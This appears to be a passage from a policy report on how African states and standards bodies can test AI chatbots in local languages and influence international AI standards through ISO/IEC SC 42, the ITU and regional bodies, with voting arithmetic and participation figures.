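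Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also spoke at the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Despite its similar name, that is a separate group of fifteen organisations, led by civil society.

### Whether local testing reduces dependence

One aim of the Eswatini centre is to reduce Africa's reliance on outside institutions to evaluate AI, according to AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, and Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. How realistic this is depends on what the centre tries to assess.

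A standards body or university could afford to test a chatbot's everyday answers. If three Kiswahili speakers each judged 500 answers at two minutes per answer, the work would take 50 hours. At that rate, testing five languages every month would take 3,000 hours a year, or a little under two full-time jobs. Someone would also have to write the questions, train the reviewers and settle their disagreements. The testing would need very little computing power because the chatbot runs on the supplier's machines.

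Local reviewers would also do this job better than most foreign ones. A laboratory in London would have to hire siSwati speakers to judge whether advice to a pregnant woman in rural Eswatini was safe, and might not think to ask about the local clinic's opening hours.

Computing power matters more for automated attacks, where software tries many thousands of prompts to find a weakness, and for tests in which researchers run or retrain a large model themselves. An African laboratory could rent the machines, though they would often be in a foreign data centre and priced in dollars. It might also use a foreign AI model to grade the answers, which would bring back some dependence on foreign technology.

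Lack of access to models is the hardest limit to remove. The joint exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose developers let researchers download the weights. With a closed model, testers see only the answers. The developer can change the model during a test, and may suspend an account that sends hundreds of attack prompts. British and American government testers have examined some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Eswatini, with a little over a million people, has much less leverage to negotiate such agreements.

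A large group of buyers would have more bargaining power. If health ministries across a regional bloc refused to buy any chatbot unless its supplier gave testers a stable version to examine, some suppliers would probably provide one. Kenya might also gain access through its partners in the network, but it would then depend on them.

Dependence on foreign certification is less of a worry. Many companies will want a certificate that buyers abroad recognise, and African accreditors can offer equivalent accreditation once their recognition covers AI. Until then, companies could combine a European-accredited certificate with a local language test.

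The larger risk for companies may be having to pass a separate Kiswahili or Hausa test in every country with a laboratory. Countries could divide the testing by language, with Kenya or Tanzania covering Kiswahili, Nigeria covering Hausa and Yoruba, and Eswatini covering siSwati. The July 2027 summit in Mbabane could begin with a trial in which two laboratories grade the same few hundred answers and publish how often they disagree.

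## How African states take part in writing international standards

If laboratories in Nairobi and Mbabane agreed on how to grade a chatbot's answers, their governments could try to get the method into an international standard, which would give developers in California or Shenzhen a reason to use it. They could take it to SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies, or to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, whose members are governments. African states are better organised at the ITU, but SC 42 writes more of the texts that matter for AI safety.

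### How a country changes an ISO/IEC text

A national standards body can join SC 42 as a participating or an observing member. Participating members must vote on the committee's drafts and can send experts to the working groups that write them. Observers receive the documents and can comment, but have no vote within the committee. A participating member that keeps missing votes and meetings can lose its status, so observing may be the sensible choice for a body with few staff.

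A national "mirror committee" follows the international committee's work and settles the country's position. South Africa's mirror committee for small boats, ISO TC188 South Africa, is just a group of volunteers who meet four times a year to discuss drafts, comment and vote. Rwanda's standards board pairs its national committees with those of the East African Community and ARSO, and participates in 28 ISO committees, according to its *List of EACS/TCs with Liaison committee*. In Kenya, Technical Committee 94, which drafted the code of practice for AI, would be the natural mirror for SC 42.

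Suppose that committee wants a draft on evaluating language systems to state that English test results are not evidence of safety in Kiswahili. If Kenya were a participating member, it would go about it like this:

1. The committee sends a comment that identifies the clause, gives a technical reason and proposes new wording.
2. A Kenyan expert argues for the change in the working group. Experts there speak for themselves and not for their countries, so the Kenyan might win over a Japanese or Indian colleague who has met the same problem.
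3. The group accepts, amends or rejects the comment and records its decision.
4. The revised draft goes to a ballot, and Kenya votes.

A good comment can change the text even if only one country sends it. By the ballot, members can do little more than accept or reject what the group has written.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is working on this subject through a joint group on language processing with ISO's committee on language and terminology. In its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 expected a text on evaluating language systems to reach a late-stage ballot within a year, so the easiest time to change it may have passed. But the joint group also planned to propose a project on building and maintaining corpora, the collections of language data that developers use to train and test their systems. African researchers who have built corpora for Hausa or Kiswahili would have a lot to contribute.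 Another new joint group covers AI in finance, where Kenya could raise the problem of borrowers with irregular incomes.

### What a bloc of African votes could change

By default, a decision needs a simple majority of the participating members that vote, according to ISO/IEC procedures. The main steps in writing a standard have stricter rules:

- A new project needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them also have to promise to work on it.
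- A committee draft needs consensus, or a two-thirds vote if consensus is in doubt.
- An enquiry draft or final draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it.

National bodies outside the committee can also vote on enquiry and final drafts. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

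Suppose SC 42 holds an enquiry ballot on a chatbot-testing standard that ignores African languages. Suppose also that 45 participating members vote, five of them African, along with 15 other national bodies, ten of them African. The draft passes only if at least 30 of the 45 participating members vote in favour and no more than 15 of all 60 votes are against.

| Who votes against | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
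|---|---|---|---|
| The five African participating members | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | Passes |
| All 15 African bodies | 40 of 45 (89%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | Passes |
| All 15 African bodies and India | 39 of 45 (87%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | Fails |

The African bodies would be one vote short of blocking the draft on their own. Even with India's help they would only delay it, because SC 42 could revise the text and hold another ballot. They could not use their votes to add a clause on Kiswahili, although the risk of a failed ballot might persuade the editors to take a comment more seriously.

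Turnout would matter. If another 15 African bodies voted against the draft, 30 of the 75 votes would be against it, or 40%, far more than needed to block it. But some smaller African countries hold a lesser form of ISO membership that generally carries no vote on drafts.

Five African participating members would also be just enough to staff a new project, such as a method for testing chatbots in languages with little training data. If 45 members voted, the five would need support from 25 others. This looks achievable, since speakers of many Asian languages have the same problem and no member would have to give anything up. Proposing such a project also seems a better use of joint votes than blocking other members' drafts. There is no public sign that African bodies coordinate their votes or comments on SC 42's texts.

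### Africa's seats on SC 42

SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members. The committee says more than a third of its national bodies are from developing countries, but these may well include China and India, so the figure is weak evidence of African participation.

Five of the 41 participating members in a public list that seems to date from 2024 are African: the bodies of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The total roughly matches ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), which gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another.

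| Region | Participating members, about 2024 |
|---|---|
| Europe | 20 |
| Asia, including the Middle East and Turkey | 12 |
| Africa | 5 |
| Americas | 3 |
| Oceania | 1 |

Africa did better than the Americas by this count, but only about one in eleven AU members took part. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list. They may have been among the 25 observers at the time, whose names are unclear. They may also have joined since, as SC 42 had eight more participating members by September 2025.

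Members also have to attend meetings. Attendance lists exist for JTC 1, the ISO and IEC information technology committee that includes SC 42. South Africa and Zimbabwe were among the 28 participating members at its May 2024 meeting in Darwin (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024)). The 25 members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo included 13 from Europe and two from Africa, Nigeria and South Africa (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026)).

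Africa is least represented in the posts that organise the work. A November page from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 17 officer positions in SC 42, one of them held by an African. Avashlin Moodley of South Africa was one of two convenors of the language group, representing the language and terminology committee. A country can therefore influence an AI text through a related committee, even without a seat on SC 42.

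Small countries can hold senior posts in international standards bodies. Ireland, with just over five million people, already led the ISO/IEC SC 42 working group on trustworthy AI when SC 42 chose another Irish convenor to lead the group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. That convenor's term runs from 2025 to 2027. Ireland is also the European base of several large technology companies, which probably makes experts easier to find.

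Organisations that are not national bodies can become "liaisons", which see documents and contribute to the work but have no vote. In June 2026 ISO listed 28 liaisons with SC 42. At least ten were European, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and a trade union confederation. ARSO, the AU and the African Telecommunications Union were not on the list. If ARSO became a liaison, it could pass drafts and comments between SC 42 and national bodies that have no time to follow the committee themselves.

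### The Kigali Agreement

ISO and ARSO signed the Kigali Agreement on 9 October 2025, during ISO's annual meeting in Rwanda. They agreed to coordinate standards development, encourage alignment of their work programmes, and promote alignment between national and regional standards. ISO's announcement lists no separate duties for each side, gives no targets, and does not mention AI.

The agreement runs for five years, alongside ISO's next action plan for developing countries. It does not appear to give ARSO a vote in ISO committees. The announcement is mostly about bringing international standards into Africa, and a country could adopt every standard SC 42 publishes without having influenced any of them. ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, also spoke of helping national bodies shape solutions that reflect local needs.

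ISO says the Vienna Agreement, its arrangement with the European standards body CEN, inspired the Kigali Agreement with ARSO. The Vienna Agreement lets one side lead the drafting of a text, and both sides then vote on it. SC 42 has used it to work with the European committee on AI, which brings together more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU. ARSO has no known AI committee, so SC 42 would have nobody to work with on the African side. Even a small committee would probably increase African influence on AI standards more than anything in the text of the Kigali Agreement.

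By 6 December 2026, 14 months after the signing, neither organisation appeared to have published any results from the agreement, on AI or any other subject. Some coordination may have gone unreported, since aligning two work programmes is administrative work that rarely makes the news.

### The telecommunications route

At the ITU, African governments hold a little over a quarter of the 194 votes and usually negotiate as a group. The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) prepares their common proposals. Governments and regulators submit ideas, ATU working groups combine them into drafts, and preparatory meetings decide which drafts African states will support. African delegates then defend the agreed texts together. There is no known equivalent for SC 42, where each national standards body prepares its own comments.

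The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, held every four years, is the most important meeting for this work. It sets up the study groups that write the ITU's technical standards and passes resolutions that direct their work. At its 2024 meeting in New Delhi, the assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The resolution gave the study groups a mandate to work on AI standards for telecommunications and digital technology, but it set no safety requirements for AI systems.

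African states submitted 37 proposals to the 2024 assembly and got 34 of them adopted, according to Telecoms Chamber's *Africa Leaves Accra with Digital Standards Blueprint for 2028*. Experts from 13 African countries also gained 29 leadership roles in ITU study groups.

This is an impressive record, but it is hard to interpret without the texts. An assembly can adopt a proposal after changing most of it, and some of the 34 may have matched what other regions wanted anyway. The account also does not specify how many concerned AI. As for the leadership roles, ITU (2025) devotes a section of its activity report to vice-chairs who do not attend, so a title is no guarantee of influence. (The problem may have nothing to do with African vice-chairs in particular.)

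In 2026, African ministers, regulators and technical experts met in Accra for five days at the first African preparatory meeting for the 2028 assembly. Ghana's communications regulator hosted it with the ITU and the ATU. The agenda included AI governance, cybersecurity, undersea cables, and the regulation of messaging and streaming services. Speakers called for technology-neutral standards that leave room for new companies.

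The most specific result was a set of proposals for a single emergency number across Africa, compatible with 112 and 911. Telecoms Chamber reports a clearer common agenda on AI but no agreed text. The discussions are meant to inform Africa's common positions for 2028, so delegates have about two years to agree on an AI text.

A proposal on AI security would suit the ITU fairly well. Telecoms companies use AI to run their networks, and an attacker who poisoned the data behind such a system could cut off service to a city. The ITU also works with other organisations on AI and the authenticity of multimedia, which is relevant to the deepfakes that the AU's strategy warns about. The ITU would be a less natural place to decide how a hospital should test a chatbot in Hausa.

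Telecoms regulators go to the ITU and national standards bodies go to SC 42, so the two groups of officials may seldom meet. The ATU could share with ARSO its method of building common proposals at very little cost.

### The UN Global Dialogue

African states can also try to influence AI rules in forums that write no standards. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts, partly to give countries with less AI capacity a larger part in the discussion. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, the Global Center on AI Governance asked for commitments to human rights "redlines" for AI, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to expand computing power in the Global South. Neither request sets a requirement that a product could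 be tested against, but political agreement on a redline could lead to demand for a standard that defines it.

Spiniello's October 2026 analysis of the AU as a maker of AI rules starts from the dialogue. Spiniello criticises an influential account by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, which describes the United States, China and the European Union as the three centres of digital power. That account explains well why rules from those places spread, but it treats other countries mainly as recipients. Spiniello asks how the AU can influence norms when participation is formally broad but a few powers control the infrastructure, agendas and concepts.

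SC 42 partly fits that description. Any national standards body can apply to join, but an American chairs the committee, the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and Europeans, North Americans and East Asians led most of its groups in 2024. The ITU fits the description less well, if the figures from New Delhi are a fair guide. African states can evidently set part of an agenda when they prepare together for several years, but this does not give them control over the companies that build AI models.

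### Why so few African bodies take part in SC 42

#### Travel

Cost is the most obvious explanation. None of SC 42's first 15 full meetings took place in Africa. Nine were in Asia, Europe or the United States, and six were online because of the pandemic. Since then, about half of the roughly 250 people at each meeting have attended remotely, so delegates no longer have to pay for travel. But remote delegates miss the dinner conversations that probably still help people win support for a clause.

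Travel is also cheap compared with other things governments are being asked to fund. If sending one expert to SC 42's meetings cost $10,000 a year, twenty African countries could each send someone for a total of $200,000 a year. That would be 0.1% of the $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa proposed in a report by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and France's development finance agency (iAfrica, 2026). The report's main finding, that African regulatory capacity has grown without bringing much influence over global AI rules, is also consistent with the situation at SC 42.

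#### Experts and their time

A shortage of experts is a more convincing explanation. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. If each project took two working days a month to follow, a country following only five would need ten days a month, about half of a full-time job. A standards body that also inspects factories and certifies food would struggle to spare someone for that long, and a university lecturer would need an employer willing to release them.

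But the experts do not all have to be leading AI researchers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with the government institutes that test it, and that those institutes had largely stayed out of the committee's work. Kenya's testers, who took part in the joint government exercise in ten languages, may therefore know more about testing chatbots in Kiswahili than anyone now on the committee.

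The emigration of specialists is a plausible cause of the shortage, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on standards work. An engineer who moves from Lagos to London may stop advising Nigeria's standards body, or may never have heard of it. Because so much of the work is online, an African body could still ask an emigrant to serve as its expert.

#### Industry

Large companies have an advantage because they can pay people to write standards. The American mirror committee for SC 42 has included IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States has only one vote, but Microsoft can afford to keep an engineer on a draft for three years, and that engineer will often offer to write the next clause.

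ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports that many new information technology standards start in industry consortia, partly because some people think working there is easier or faster than working in ISO and the IEC. Approved consortia can then submit finished texts for adoption as ISO/IEC standards. An African body that first sees a text at this stage has missed most of the decisions about it. This is fair evidence that companies have a head start, but it does not show that they keep African bodies out.

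#### Priorities

At least 16 African national bodies, about half of the membership, participated in ISO's committee on toilets that work without sewers, according to ANSI's *Participation ISO/PC 305 Sustainable Non-sewered Sanitation Systems*. None of the explanations above accounts for this. The participants included the standards bodies of Benin, Niger and Gabon, which are small and would have faced about the same travel costs as for SC 42. Senegal shared the secretariat with the United States.

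The comparison is imperfect because a committee on one kind of toilet has far less work than one with 61 projects, sanitation engineers are easier to find than AI testers, and outside money may have helped. Still, it suggests that African bodies do take part when a subject matters to them and someone shares the work. ARSO's members have put food, medicines, textiles and cars ahead of AI, which is reasonable for countries that trade far more textiles than software. Low priority and a lack of expert time therefore seem to be better explanations than travel costs, though one committee is weak evidence.

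JTC 1 wants more developing countries to take part and plans to hold more meetings online, which would help with travel but not with the workload. Sharing the work, as Senegal did, might help more. ISO's *Guidance on twinning* describes pairing an experienced member with a less experienced one, which learns to lead meetings, build consensus and manage projects. The IEC has a similar mentoring programme, in which Brazil has worked with Cabo Verde (IEC's *Participation and engagement*). SC 42's language group would be a good place to try such a pairing, since it had a French and a South African convenor in 2024 and its planned project on corpora needs people who know languages that the large developers have neglected.
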